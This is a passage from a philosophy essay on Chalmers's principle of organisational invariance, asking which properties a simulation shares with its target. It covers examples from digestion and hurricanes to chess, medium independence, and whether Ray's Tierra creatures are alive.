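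Kanai and Ma conclude that the circuit does not share the original's organisation. Chalmers's definition gives the same result if each component must stay in one region, but that requirement also excludes computers with virtual memory, which move stored values around. A looser requirement that included those computers might also include the circuit. Kanai and Ma leave open whether having a lasting component matters to consciousness.

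A model can also be too coarse. Some traffic simulations treat cars as a fluid and track its density and speed on each stretch of road. They may predict jams accurately, but they have no part for each car, so they can't share the pattern of interaction among the cars. Models of the mind often have a similar problem. Egan (2012) argues that computational models in cognitive science typically do not meet Chalmers's conditions for implementation. She is criticising his claim to have provided a foundation for the field, but her argument also suggests how demanding the proviso is. A psychologist's program may explain how people remember word lists without sharing their causal topology.

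Accurate output is therefore never enough to show that a simulation is of the right sort to keep organisational invariants, and someone has to look at how it works inside. None of this refutes the claim that the right sort of simulation does keep them.

### Properties that a simulation has anyway

The other half of the rule, that a simulation lacks every property that is not an organisational invariant, is false as it stands. A processor running at 60 °C can simulate a cup of tea at 60 °C, a one-tonne computer can simulate a one-tonne boulder, and an ordinary silicon chip can simulate a silicon crystal. Temperature, weight and composition are not organisational invariants, yet in each case the simulation shares that property with the thing it simulates. Chalmers was discussing computational simulations, but other kinds provide even plainer cases. Naval engineers, for example, simulate the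 sea with real waves in wave tanks.

The examples don't undermine the idea behind the rule, because in each of them the property comes from the equipment. The processor would stay at about 60 °C even if the simulated tea went cold. A harder calculation may warm the chip, but simulating a snowstorm can take as much computation as simulating a fire.

The natural repair is to limit the rule to properties that a simulation has because it reproduces its target's causal topology. Reproducing that topology makes a simulation of an X an X exactly when being an X is an organisational invariant. This goes beyond Chalmers's wording, though he comes close to saying it in the 1993 paper. He writes that any stomach implements some computation but that this is irrelevant to its digesting anything, whereas he claims that a system is cognitive "in virtue of implementing some computation".

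The repaired rule also suggests a test, which is to change the equipment and keep the computation. If being an X is an organisational invariant, the simulation will be an X whether it runs on relays, on water valves or on people with flags. If it is not, the definition implies that some system has the topology of an X without being one. That system implements the same CSA, so it is a case in which the computation is present and the property is missing. We can therefore state the rule in a form that holds in both directions:

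*Every system that implements the CSA of an X, and is in the corresponding state, is an X if and only if being an X is an organisational invariant.*

The warm processor is not a counterexample to this version, because the same program could run on a cold machine. But the new version is true almost by definition, since sharing a causal topology at a given grain just means implementing the same CSA. The repair removes the counterexamples, but it also makes clear that the rule can establish little without further premises.

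### The same grain throughout

Whether a property is an organisational invariant can depend on the grain at which the simulation matches the original. A table with 10,000 entries can hold the sum of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. As a simulation of a pocket calculator, it has none of the calculator's inner workings, but it really does add within its range, because adding depends only on which outputs go with which inputs. It doesn't carry the one, because carrying is a step between input and output, and the table has no such step. Only a simulation that matches the calculator at a finer grain will keep that property.

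Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, restate the rule using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. Each level of description groups together states that the next, more detailed level would separate. If *g* maps each physical state to the algorithmic state it realises, a property P depends only on the algorithm when, for some function F, P(s) = F(g(s)) for every physical state s. The algorithmic state is then enough to determine P. They define the critical level for a property as the coarsest level that keeps everything the property depends on. Simulation preserves a property if the property's critical level is the algorithm or something coarser. On this basis, they count digital currency as real currency but do not count a digital tikka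 masala as a tikka masala.

This is close to Chalmers's rule, but "finer" means different things in the two schemes. Marr's most detailed description includes the materials. In Chalmers's scheme, a finer grain adds parts and states but never materials, so a CSA with an element for every molecule in a curry still leaves open whether those elements are molecules or billiard balls. A finer grain can therefore make carrying the one an organisational invariant, but it can't do the same for being a curry.

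Describing a mind's organisation at too coarse a grain gives absurd results. *The Conscious Mind* points out that the two halves of the brain probably realise a simple two-component organisation. If sharing that organisation were enough to have a mind, a pair of suitably connected switches could have one. Chalmers usually chooses the level of neurons, which avoids this problem, but he allows that a finer level might be necessary.

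That possibility matters because the argument is valid only if its premises are about the same grain. An earlier paper by Ma and Kanai, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), warns that a system may simulate a causal process at one level but lack the organisation that matters at another. Suppose that experience depends only on the pattern of interactions among molecules inside neurons, and that a program reproduces only the pattern among whole neurons. Then experience depends on causal topology alone, and the program shares a causal topology with the brain, but it doesn't follow that the program has experiences. A finer grain makes it more plausible that experience depends only on topology, but a simulation with that topology is then harder to build.

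Kanai and Ma concede that they have no principle for choosing the grain. They say this does not affect their theorem, because it applies once somebody has fixed the grain. That is correct, but until then the theorem cannot be used to judge any actual simulation of a brain.

### Whether the rule only moves the question

To apply the rule, one must already know whether being an X is an organisational invariant, so a critic can object that the rule only replaces one hard question with another. A post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities makes a version of this objection against Mark O'Brien, a defender of machine consciousness. According to the post, a simulation reproduces the relevant aspects of a thing and leaves out the rest. A simulated flight to Paris takes nobody to Paris, but the route that the program works out is a real route. For the flight, we know which aspects are relevant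 because we know whether we want a route or a journey, but we don't know which aspects of the brain are relevant to consciousness. Assuming that a computation can reproduce them therefore begs the question.

Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, gives a reason to think this ignorance will be hard to overcome. We can see without a theory that a simulated solar system contains no moving planets and that a computational heart pumps no blood. But only the one who feels can observe feeling, so we can't tell by looking whether a simulation lacks feeling as it lacks motion. If Harnad is right, the rule doesn't help us decide about feeling, and we don't need it for planets or hearts.

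He also objects to the idea that the simulation shares its target's causal structure. The equation x² + y² = r² captures the form of a circle without being round, and he thinks a planetary simulation mirrors gravity in the same formal way. The machine does have a causal structure, but he considers it the "wrong" one because it is that of hardware executing an algorithm. The comparison with the equation is weak, because an equation on a page does nothing, while in a running program a change to the stored position of Jupiter changes the later stored position of Saturn. Harnad and Chalmers agree that simulated planets don't move through space, since such movement is not an organisational invariant. They disagree about whether feeling is more like moving or more like having a causal loop.

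Chalmers answers the complaint by arguing that different cases call for different kinds of evidence. The concept of a hurricane includes wind and air, so anyone who understands the word can work out that being a hurricane is not an organisational invariant. He finds nothing in the concept of a mind that so obviously rules out having a mind as an organisational invariant.

This answers people who treat the hurricane as proof that no simulated mind could be real. O'Brien claimed no more than this in his response to the blog post, where he said he discussed simulation only to show that consciousness might be independent of its physical basis. The lack of an obvious obstacle does not support a stronger conclusion. In 1700, the everyday concept of water did not include hydrogen, but water turned out to require it. Experience might likewise require a particular material or physical process that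 is not part of our concept of experience. Chalmers accepts that he needs a separate argument here, and he bases it on imagined cases in which silicon chips gradually replace a conscious person's neurons.

Kanai and Ma try to use the rule to shift the burden of proof. They argue that anyone who denies that a brain simulation is conscious must identify the structure it lacks. Their theorem doesn't support this one-sided demand. It implies only that if the brain is conscious and the simulation is not, then either the simulation lacks some of the brain's organisation or consciousness depends on more than organisation. Someone who claims the simulation is conscious has as much reason to rule out both possibilities as a critic has to establish one of them. Chandaria and colleagues are more even-handed, and treat comparing a mind to a calculator as no less conditional than comparing it to a hurricane.

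The rule is still useful because it replaces a vague question about whether simulations are real with a definite test. We imagine changing everything about an X except its causal pattern, then ask whether the result is still an X.

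## Properties that a simulation keeps and properties that it loses

Most properties fail this test, because they depend on something besides the causal pattern. Chalmers gives digestion, flying and being a tube of toothpaste as examples. Changing one thing at a time shows what each property depends on.

### Material and shape

When a person digests a meal, acid and enzymes break the food into molecules small enough for the body to absorb. Chalmers imagines someone gradually replacing the parts involved with pieces of metal that affect one another in the same pattern. Where an enzyme cut a protein in two, one piece of metal might push two others apart, with effects that correspond to each effect of the cut. After enough replacements, the pattern remains, but no food breaks down and nobody gets any energy from it. A simulated stomach also keeps the pattern, in memory cells instead of metal,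 without digesting any food.

Chalmers also uses digestion to answer a complaint about his theory of implementation. The theory implies that every physical system implements some computation, so a critic may feel that being a computation doesn't distinguish thought from other processes. Chalmers replies that his SPARC computer could have implemented a stomach's computation without digesting anything, so implementing that computation can't be what makes the stomach's process digestion. Few processes are what they are because of a computation they implement, and Chalmers has to show that thinking is one of them.

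Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, draws a similar distinction from scientific practice. Scientists run computer simulations of weather systems, galaxies and the erosion of rock, but they don't explain what a galaxy does by citing computations it performs, as they do with nervous systems. Maley assumes that some things compute and others do not, whereas Chalmers allows that everything computes and asks whether the computing matters. On either approach, a computer's ability to simulate a stomach is no reason to think that digestion is a kind of computing.

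A tube of toothpaste stops being one if someone deforms the tube into a sphere or replaces the toothpaste with peanut butter. Either change can preserve the causal pattern in which pressure on the container pushes some of the contents out through a hole.

### Speed and heat

The rules of a combinatorial-state automaton do not specify physical quantities such as length, time or mass, so a property that requires a certain amount of such a quantity is not an organisational invariant.

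The temperature of a gas can change while the pattern of interaction among its particles stays the same. In an idealised gas, hard balls fly about in a box and bounce off one another and off the walls without losing energy. The absolute temperature is proportional to the average of ½mv², the kinetic energy of a ball with mass m and speed v. If every ball's speed halves at the same moment and its direction doesn't change, each ball follows the path it would have followed anyway and hits the same balls in the same order, but everything takes twice as long. Because kinetic energy depends on the square of the speed, the absolute temperature falls to a quarter of its original value. A gas that started at 300 kelvin (27 °C) is now at 75 kelvin (−198 °C).

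A hurricane also depends on speed, because meteorologists require sustained winds of at least 119 kilometres an hour. If the whole pattern of a storm unfolded at a tenth of its normal speed, winds of 200 kilometres an hour would become a breeze of 20. A hurricane depends on shape and material too. In the version with slow billiard balls, the balls that correspond to parcels of air could lie in long rows in a warehouse, with no eye and nothing going round it. Speeding the balls up and rearranging them into a spiral would still not make them a hurricane, because a hurricane also needs air and water.

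### Location and surroundings

Flying depends on where the aeroplane is. Chalmers says that we can move an aeroplane to the ground without changing its causal topology, but it will no longer be flying. Piper (2011), in *The "Human Mental State Multiple Realizability in Silicon Thesis" is False*, objects that grounding the plane does change its causal organisation, because flight involves a pattern of airflow that a parked plane lacks. He makes the same objection to the metal stomach, which lacks the pattern of enzyme activity.

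Piper's objection about the plane is fair if the system includes the air around it, but we can repair the example by replacing the air too. In a system of memory cells with the right topology, the cells that correspond to parcels of air act on the cells that correspond to the wings in the pattern Piper has in mind, yet nothing flies. His objection about the stomach is weaker, because Chalmers stipulates that the pieces of metal keep the pattern, though they lack the chemistry. Piper thinks that causation can't be separated from the medium, and points out that the same bullet has different effects in gas, water, glass and steel. But replacement parts can keep a causal topology without exerting the original forces.

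Some mental properties also depend on what is outside the system. Suppose Anna knows there is milk in her fridge, and somebody drinks it while she is at work. Nothing in her brain has changed, and she still believes there is milk, but she no longer knows it, because nobody can know something false. On some accounts, the content of a belief depends on the surroundings too. If a woman in another town has a brain in exactly the same state as Anna's, each believes her own fridge contains milk, so their beliefs are about different fridges and one can be true while the other is false.

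Chalmers makes an exception for such properties when he claims that mental properties are organisational invariants. A system with the topology of Anna's brain would contribute as much to knowledge as her brain does, and in both cases the world would have to supply the rest. He says the same about belief. If part of a belief's content depends only on what is inside the head (its narrow content), the simulation would keep that part. The milk example is therefore no evidence against simulated minds in particular, since Anna herself loses the knowledge in the same way.

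### Pattern alone

A system with a causal loop keeps it through any change that preserves the system's causal topology, because the loop is part of that topology. Most everyday properties do not depend on topology alone, but some nearly do.

Calculating is one of the properties that a simulation keeps. Gears, circuits and people with flags can all add. However, the pattern of states doesn't determine what the states stand for. Suppose a circuit element's output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the element computes the logical function AND. If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the same element computes OR. What the element calculates therefore depends partly on a convention. The same convention is available for a simulation and its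 target, so the simulation is no worse off in this respect.

Chess also seems to depend on pattern alone. The Open University's teaching page *Formal systems* explains that it doesn't matter what the pieces are made of. People have served as pieces, a knight could be a piece of broccoli, and each square of the board could be in a different county. Players only have to be able to tell which piece is which and where it is, and to follow the rules.

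In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland (1981) shows how different two versions of the same game can look. His example is a solitaire game played on a board with 33 holes. Every hole except the central one starts with a peg. The player jumps one peg over a neighbouring peg into an empty hole and removes the jumped peg. The aim is to finish with a single peg in the centre.

Haugeland then describes a game with two baskets and 33 dominoes, each marked with a letter and a number. All the dominoes start in the first basket except D4, which starts in the second, and the aim is to end with only D4 in the first basket. To make a move, the player chooses three dominoes with the same letter and consecutive numbers, or with the same number and consecutive letters, and switches each to the other basket. The move is legal if the middle domino and one of the other two are in the first basket and the remaining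 domino is in the second.

This is the peg game in another form. The letter and number on a domino give the row and column of a hole, and a domino in the first basket corresponds to a hole with a peg in it. If the player switches D2, D3 and D4 at the start, D2 and D3 go into the second basket and D4 goes into the first, which corresponds to the peg in D2 jumping over the one in D3 and landing in D4. Haugeland calls two such games formally equivalent, meaning that each position in one corresponds to exactly one position in the other, the starting positions correspond, and a player who can get from one position to another in either game can get between the corresponding positions in the other.

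Formal equivalence is a weaker condition than a shared causal topology. It matches whole positions in one game with whole positions in the other, so the games need not have corresponding parts. It also concerns which moves are legal, not what causes them; the pegs and dominoes stay where they are until somebody moves them. Haugeland thinks such equivalences are possible because a game like this is self-contained. The weather and the colour of the pegs do not affect which moves are legal. He contrasts this with politics and courtship, where almost anything might matter.

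Even so, a simulated game of chess may not always be a game of chess. A computer that replays a recorded game shows a legal series of positions, but like the pegged drum it only plays back a single run. It is less clear whether a game needs players who mean to play it. If a swarm of asteroids happened to follow the rules of chess reliably, people would disagree about whether a game was going on. Anyone who thinks that a game requires intentions has to settle whether a simulation can have them before deciding whether simulated players really play.

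| Property | What it needs besides the pattern | A change that keeps the pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digesting | Certain chemicals | Metal pieces replace acid and enzymes | No food breaks down |
| Being a tube of toothpaste | A shape and a material | The tube becomes a sphere, or peanut butter replaces the paste | No tube, or no toothpaste |
| Temperature | A certain energy of motion | Every ball in a gas moves at half speed | 300 K becomes 75 K |
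| Being a hurricane | Speed, shape, air and water | Slow billiard balls replace the air and water | No hurricane |
| Flying | A position above the ground | Memory cells replace the plane and the air | Nothing leaves the ground |
| Knowing that there is milk in the fridge | Milk in the fridge | Somebody drinks the milk | A false belief |
| Playing chess | Perhaps the intention to play | Ships replace the pieces | Still chess |
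| Calculating | A convention about what states stand for | Gears replace circuits | The same sums |
| Having a causal loop | Nothing | Any change that keeps the topology | Still a loop |

### Mousetraps and artificial hearts

A kind is multiply realisable if things of that kind can be made in physically different ways. Multiple realisability is easy to confuse with organisational invariance, partly because philosophers have used both ideas to argue that minds don't require human brains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Hilary Putnam introduced multiple realisability into the philosophy of mind in the 1960s to argue against the view that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. Humans, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain. If that view were right, they would all have to share a physical-chemical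 state that occurred exactly when they were in pain.

Putnam's argument suggests that pain doesn't require the same physical state in every species. This is weaker than saying that any material will do if it supports the right pattern. Mousetraps illustrate the difference. A mousetrap can use a spring-loaded bar, a sheet of glue or a box with a one-way door. But as Piccinini points out in *Information Processing, Computation, and Medium Independence*, it has to be able to catch mice, which are a specific, concrete kind of thing. If we replaced both the trap and the mouse with memory cells that interact in the same pattern, the result couldn't catch a mouse.

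An artificial heart can do a natural heart's job without sharing its causal topology. The purpose of a heartbeat, as Maley notes, is to pump blood, and a device of metal and plastic can do that. Some of these devices drive the blood with a spinning rotor and have no chambers that fill and contract, so their causal topology differs from a natural heart's. A detailed simulation of a natural heart might share its topology but would pump no blood, so sharing the topology is not enough to do the job.

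### Medium independence

Medium independence is closer to organisational invariance. A process is medium-independent if we can specify it without mentioning the physical properties of what it operates on. The rules of the peg game are an example, because they apply just as well to marbles or, on a large enough board, to Haugeland's helicopters. Haugeland later used the term "medium independence" for this feature of formal systems. In 2003, Justin Garson used it for a structure that many physical mechanisms can have, such as the pattern in a series of pulses from a nerve cell. Garson says in a comment on Piccinini's post that he had read Haugeland years earlier and forgotten where the term came from.

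Piccinini adapted Garson's idea to define computation. In his version, as Maley quotes it, the rule that a process follows must be sensitive only to certain kinds of difference in what the process operates on. A computer's circuits, for example, respond to differences in voltage but not in colour. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026), a conference abstract, describes as common the view that all computation is medium-independent, and gives digestion as a contrasting case.

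Medium independence differs slightly from organisational invariance. Garson applies the term "medium independence" to static patterns as well as to processes. For instance, the sequence 10110 can be a row of ink marks on paper. The marks don't affect one another, so rearranging them as 01101 changes the sequence but not their causal topology. A pattern can therefore be medium-independent in Garson's sense without being an organisational invariant.

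For processes in which parts act on one another, organisational invariance and medium-independence nearly coincide. A combinatorial-state automaton specifies such a process without mentioning anything physical, so the process is medium-independent, and any system that implements the automaton goes through it. The main remaining difference is the level of detail. Piccinini remarks that a Dell computer simulating an Apple computes the same function but typically has a different architecture and goes through a different process. The simulation shares the medium-independent property of computing that function, but may not share the Apple's finer organisation.

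Organisational invariance and medium independence are both stronger than multiple realisability. Piccinini says that a medium-independent process is also multiply realisable except in odd cases, such as a process as large as the universe, which would leave no room for a second version. But many multiply realisable kinds, such as mousetraps, are not medium-independent.

Maley argues that Piccinini's definition of medium independence is too broad. His example is a cylinder lock, in which the notches of a key push a row of pins to different heights and the cylinder turns only if all the pins line up. Keys can differ in material, colour and temperature, since only the sequence of heights matters. Maley says that the lock therefore follows a medium-independent rule under the definition and counts as a computer, which he considers plainly wrong. Piccinini could require instead that somebody has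 defined the rule in abstract terms from the start. That requirement works for machines people design, but nobody has supplied such a definition for the brain, so the brain could never count as computing.

A lock distinguishes a key whose cuts have the right sequence of heights from other keys, and it keeps a door shut. A program that simulates the lock can also check the sequence if someone types in the heights, much as a computer checks a password. But it can't keep a door shut, because that takes a piece of metal in the door frame.

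### Connecting a simulation to the world

We define many functional kinds, like the lock, by what their members do, but the definitions also mention physical inputs or outputs, such as mice, blood or a door. A system's causal topology cannot guarantee that it deals with any of these, so such kinds are not organisationally invariant.

They can pass a more limited test, in which we hold the physical inputs and outputs fixed and vary only what lies between them. A pacemaker, for example, detects the heart's electrical activity and sends a small pulse when a beat is late. A desktop computer that simulates both a pacemaker and a patient does not make a real heart beat. But if an engineer connects the pacemaker program to electrodes in a real patient's heart, the program receives real signals and its pulses make the heart beat. It is then a working pacemaker, even if the engineer has changed none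 of its code. Harnad's computerised thermostat, with its real thermometer and furnace, works the same way.

Such connections do much less to turn simulated digestion into real digestion. The engineer could connect a simulated stomach to valves that release acid and enzymes onto real food. The food would break down, but the acid and enzymes would be digesting it, and the program would only be controlling when they flowed. A program can do most of what a pacemaker does, because that is mainly timing pulses, but digestion is nearly all chemistry, which has to happen outside the program.

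A connected simulation also has to run at the right speed, which a causal topology does not specify. If the pacemaker program ran at a tenth of its normal speed, it would send a pulse about every ten seconds instead of every second, and the patient would faint. A simulated brain controlling a body would have a similar problem, because a falling body hits the ground in about a second however slowly the brain runs.

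Chirimuuta (2024), in *The case against medium independence*, argues that scale matters to brains for another reason. She is criticising Neal Anderson and Piccinini's claim that medium-independent properties can occur at any size or speed that allows enough variation. She says that a physical system saves energy only by exploiting features it has at its particular scale, so a code that could work at any scale would be efficient at none. She finds it "completely implausible" that biological cognition works like that. Her argument gives good reason to think that efficiency is not an organisational invariant, and efficiency matters a great deal to an animal that has to find its own food. But the argument doesn't rule out a larger, slower and more wasteful system going through the same process, just as a wasteful pump can still move the same amount of water.

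An isolated brain simulation lacks the connection to the world that perception and action require. With a camera and a robot body, it might see that the milk is gone and go out to buy some. Chalmers treats experience, by contrast, as a property that depends only on a system's internal state, so if a brain simulation has no experience, he can't explain this by its lack of a camera.

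## Whether a simulated organism is alive

Life is harder to classify than digestion or calculation. Living things take in food and build their bodies from it, which no program can do, but they also copy inherited information and pass it on, which seems more like calculation. Since the late 1980s, researchers in the field of artificial life have tried to create living things inside computers. They disagree with their critics, and with one another, about whether this is possible.

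### Langton's thesis

The computer scientist Christopher Langton organised the field's first workshop, at Los Alamos in September 1987. In an article about it the next year, he wrote that life is "a property of the organization of matter" and not of matter itself. He expected that replacing an organism's biomolecules with other things that had similar functional relationships would produce a system with similar vitality. Langton was applying a test very like Chalmers's to life several years before Chalmers proposed it.

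Biologists can use computers without accepting that a simulated organism is alive. Sober points out in *Learning from functionalism* (a 2010 reprint of an early 1990s article) that population geneticists have used computers since the 1960s to work out what their models imply. Such a computer need not be alive, just as a computer that calculates the stress on a bridge need not be a bridge. The controversial thesis, strong artificial life, is that some computer processes would themselves be living things. Langton calls this the Strong Claim in *A New Definition of Artificial Life*.

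If a simulated organism were alive, it isn't obvious which thing would be alive. Langton, in *Artificial Life*, says the computer itself would not be alive and would only support populations of informational "molecules". Olson (1997), in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, considers four candidates: pure information, pieces of hardware, physical processes in the computer, and inhabitants of a separate artificial world. The best candidate, as with other simulations, is the running process in the hardware.

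Langton's slogan also supports less than it seems to. Diamond and graphite both consist of carbon atoms, so a diamond's hardness depends on how those atoms are organised. But computer memory cells that interacted in the same pattern as a diamond's atoms would not scratch glass. The organisation that makes diamond hard includes distances and forces, which causal topology leaves out. Similarly, a biologist can agree that life has no special ingredient and could even arise from unfamiliar chemicals, but still think it needs chemistry.

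### Ray's Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes Tierra, a system he intended to "synthesize rather than simulate" life. He counts a system as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution. Each of his creatures is a short program that copies itself, not a model of any natural organism.

Tierra is a virtual computer that runs as software on an ordinary computer. Its memory, which Ray calls the soup, holds 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote one program, an ancestor 80 instructions long, and put it in the soup. The ancestor finds the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, reserves a block of memory that long, and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then gets its own virtual processor and starts to replicate too.

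Creatures compete for memory and for processor time, which Tierra gives out in small slices. When the soup is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts killing creatures, generally the oldest first, though those that make errors move up the queue. Filling the soup takes about 400,000 instructions, or two minutes on Ray's laptop.

Variation comes from random errors. Tierra changes one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that creatures copy, or about one for every 12 to 31 offspring of the ancestor. It also changes bits throughout the soup at a lower rate.

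In Tierra, a single changed bit can create a parasite. The ancestor's copying routine begins with the marker 1100. If the third digit changes, the marker becomes 1110, which marks the end of the creature. A creature with this error calculates its length as 45 instructions and produces a daughter with no copying routine. The daughter can't replicate alone, but it can use the copying routine of a normal creature nearby, because Tierra lets creatures run one another's code, though not overwrite it. With only 45 instructions to copy, the daughter outcompetes its host in conditions that favour small creatures. When hosts become scarce, most of the parasites fail to find a copying routine and die, and the hosts recover.

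Ray programmed none of these relationships. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. He later found hosts of 79 instructions that resisted them, and parasites of 51 instructions that evaded the resistance. He also found hyper-parasites, which took over a parasite's processor and made it copy them instead. After the hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, creatures evolved that could replicate only beside others like themselves. Cheats of 27 instructions then evolved and exploited this cooperation. Over several days of running, Ray collected more than 29,000 genotypes, meaning distinct sequences of instructions. He concluded that it is "rather easy to create life".

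Even by Ray's own definition, whether his creatures were alive depends on whether their evolution was open-ended, and the evidence was mixed. In long runs that favoured no particular size, creatures of about 80 instructions suddenly gave way to others of 400 to 800, but Ray had not seen them grow much larger. But in one run that favoured large creatures, they grew to more than 23,000 instructions. Chu and Ho (2007), in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, still knew of no convincing example of life in a computer, or any hard argument that it was impossible.

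### Simulation and realisation

The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee argued in 1989 that a simulation of life, however good, is not a realisation of it. He did not rule out artificial organisms, but he thought they might need the ability to make measurements. Thompson (2012) describes Pattee's wider question of whether a living thing must have a symbolic genotype and a material phenotype (the body that develops from it). In familiar organisms, DNA carries the inherited information and other molecules do most of the physical work. In Tierra, the same instructions do both jobs, and Ray compares his creatures to early RNA-based life, in which one kind of molecule may have done both. Pattee later wrote in *The Physics of Symbols* that Tierra belongs with models of life that disregard elementary physical laws altogether.

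Ray admits that nothing connects Tierra's world to the physical world. He reassures readers who fear its programs could escape, saying that programs on a virtual computer are "nothing more than data on a real computer", as harmless as a word processor's text file. This seems to concede Pattee's point, but a creature's code, unlike a text file, determines when and where the computer copies it. Changing one digit of the code can make the machine copy 45 instructions instead of 80. Tierra's software carries out every step, but the creature's code determines which steps. Ray contrasts this with most earlier simulations of evolution, in which the simulator copied whichever data structures met the programmer's criteria.

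Harnad objects that virtual life cannot be alive, just as a virtual forest fire cannot be hot, though he exempts synthetic life. The comparison is fair only if being alive is like being hot. Living things do many different things, so the swap test is easier to apply to each activity separately.

### Reproduction and natural selection

Reproduction, in the sense of making copies that can make further copies, is an organisational invariant. If someone rebuilt Tierra out of water valves, one stretch of valves would still set another to the same positions, and that stretch would then do the same to a third.

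A simulated organism can copy its organisation, but it does not build a new body. A bacterium builds one out of material from its surroundings, while a creature in Tierra only changes the states of memory cells that were already there. John von Neumann, who worked out the logic of self-reproducing machines in the 1940s, first imagined a machine that floated on a pond and assembled a copy of itself from loose parts. He later replaced it with a pattern in an abstract grid. Langton quotes him as saying that the abstract approach might throw away "the more important half" of the problem, which is how the parts are made of real things.

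Evolution by natural selection needs creatures that vary, inherit some of their differences, and reproduce more or less successfully because of them. It doesn't depend on what the creatures are made of, or on absolute speed, because the same types would spread in the same order if everything happened ten times more slowly. Evolving by selection is therefore an organisational invariant, and Tierra's population really does evolve this way. A program that only calculated gene frequencies from an equation would not evolve by selection, because nothing in it would reproduce.

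The interactions between Tierra's populations are real too. In one experiment, Ray turned off mutation and started with 20 sizes of host. Only the eight smallest were left after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the experiment with one type of parasite added, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite.

Sober's comparison of life with the mind raises a different difficulty for strong artificial life, which is in effect functionalism about life. Sober thinks internal processes are often not enough, because many biological processes relate an organism to something outside it. A plant needs light to photosynthesise, for example, and a predator needs prey. This is a good objection to calling a simulated leaf a photosynthesising leaf. It is weaker against Tierra's parasites, whose hosts are in the same memory and really supply the code that the parasites lack.

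### Metabolism and self-maintenance

In *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, Boden (1998) argues that strong artificial life is impossible because nothing in a purely virtual world metabolises. She lists nine properties that people usually associate with life, including growth, reproduction and responsiveness, and notes that all except metabolism seem abstract. She then distinguishes three meanings of "metabolism".

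The weakest sense of metabolism is dependence on energy. Langton and Ray point out that virtual creatures have this, because switching off the computer destroys them. But a spreadsheet also depends on electricity, and nobody thinks it metabolises.

In a stronger sense, each individual has its own supply of energy, which its activities use up. Grey Walter's robot "tortoises", built around 1950, met this condition because they ran on batteries and went to recharge them. Many virtual creatures have only a number that represents energy. That number can rise and fall in the same pattern as a battery's charge, but it stores no energy.

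Boden thinks that biologists mean something stronger still by "metabolism". An organism uses matter and energy to build and maintain its own body, and it stores energy for later use. Cells, for instance, use energy from outside to make substances such as ATP, which can power many different processes. Boden's example of a failed candidate is the norns, small animals in the computer game *Creatures*, which had a model biochemistry with 255 chemicals but contained no actual glucose. Metabolism in this sense fails the swap test for the same reason as digestion.

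Ray treats processor time as the equivalent of energy and memory as the equivalent of space. The analogy is partly right, since processor time is scarce in Tierra and creatures really compete for it. A programmer could also let them save it up and so budget it. But the creatures don't use processor time to hold themselves together. When the reaper kills a creature, its code stays in memory until something overwrites or alters it. A dead mouse, by contrast, soon decays because its tissues last only as long as its metabolism keeps renewing them.

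Self-maintenance is less clear-cut, because a program can repair a pattern. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela define life in terms of autopoiesis, or self-production, in which a system's processes continually regenerate its parts and its boundary. Boden describes a simulation by Milan Zeleny in which catalysts turn units of raw material into links, which join into a closed membrane. Raw material can pass through the membrane but the catalysts cannot, so they keep producing links inside it. If the membrane breaks, new bonds close the gap.

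The pattern on Zeleny's grid actually repairs itself, and it would do so in valves as well as in memory cells, so restoring an organisation is an organisational invariant. Keeping a body intact is not, because neighbouring squares of the grid need not be neighbours in the computer, and so the membrane doesn't enclose anything there. Maturana and Varela accept that such a simulation is autopoietic but deny that it is alive, because they think life requires autopoiesis in physical space.

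Boden argues that metabolism is part of our everyday concept of life, that biology confirms its importance, and that the only reason to drop it is a prior belief that life is purely abstract. These arguments don't prove that life requires metabolism. Ray could reply that biologists have studied only life on Earth, so they can't tell which of its features are essential and which are accidents of its history. But for the same reason, Langton has no evidence that organisation is enough for life.

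### When a concept is a bundle

"Alive" may not name a single property. Mules metabolise but hardly ever reproduce, yet nobody doubts that they are alive. Biologists disagree about viruses, which evolve by natural selection but have no metabolism of their own and depend on their hosts' cells much as Tierra's parasites depend on their hosts' code. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much research and debate has produced frustratingly little progress towards a definition of life.

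If "alive" refers to a bundle of properties, the result of the swap test depends on whether being alive requires all of them or only some. Suppose the bundle contains only two properties, belonging to a population that evolves by selection and having a metabolism in Boden's strongest sense. If being alive requires both, no purely virtual creature is alive. If either is enough, a good simulation of a colony of bacteria could be alive because it would still evolve. A simulated mule would not be alive, because a mule qualifies only through its metabolism.

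On the either-or definition, being alive is not an organisational invariant, because the mule stops being alive in the swap. Chalmers's original rule then implies that no simulation of a living thing is alive, which is false of the bacteria. The repaired rule avoids this mistake by implying only that some system with the causal topology of a living thing is not alive. But it doesn't identify which simulations would be alive, so we have to test each property in the bundle to find out.

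People may also have no exact formula for life, and may call something alive when it has enough of the usual properties without having settled how many are enough. Langton suggests using "animate" for a property that comes in degrees, so that a machine that reproduces but does not metabolise falls somewhere on a continuum. Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, similarly thinks biology need not decide which combination of activities makes up life.

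Langton thinks that a thing could have the whole bundle of usual functions without being alive, because living things also direct these functions towards purposes of their own. He expects that machines could evolve such purposes. If biologists discovered that life has a single underlying nature, the question of whether a simulated organism is alive would again have a single answer, which would depend on whether that nature was an organisational invariant. If they find no such nature, there may be no fact about whether a creature in Tierra is alive beyond the facts that it reproduces and evolves but does not metabolise.

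## Virtual objects

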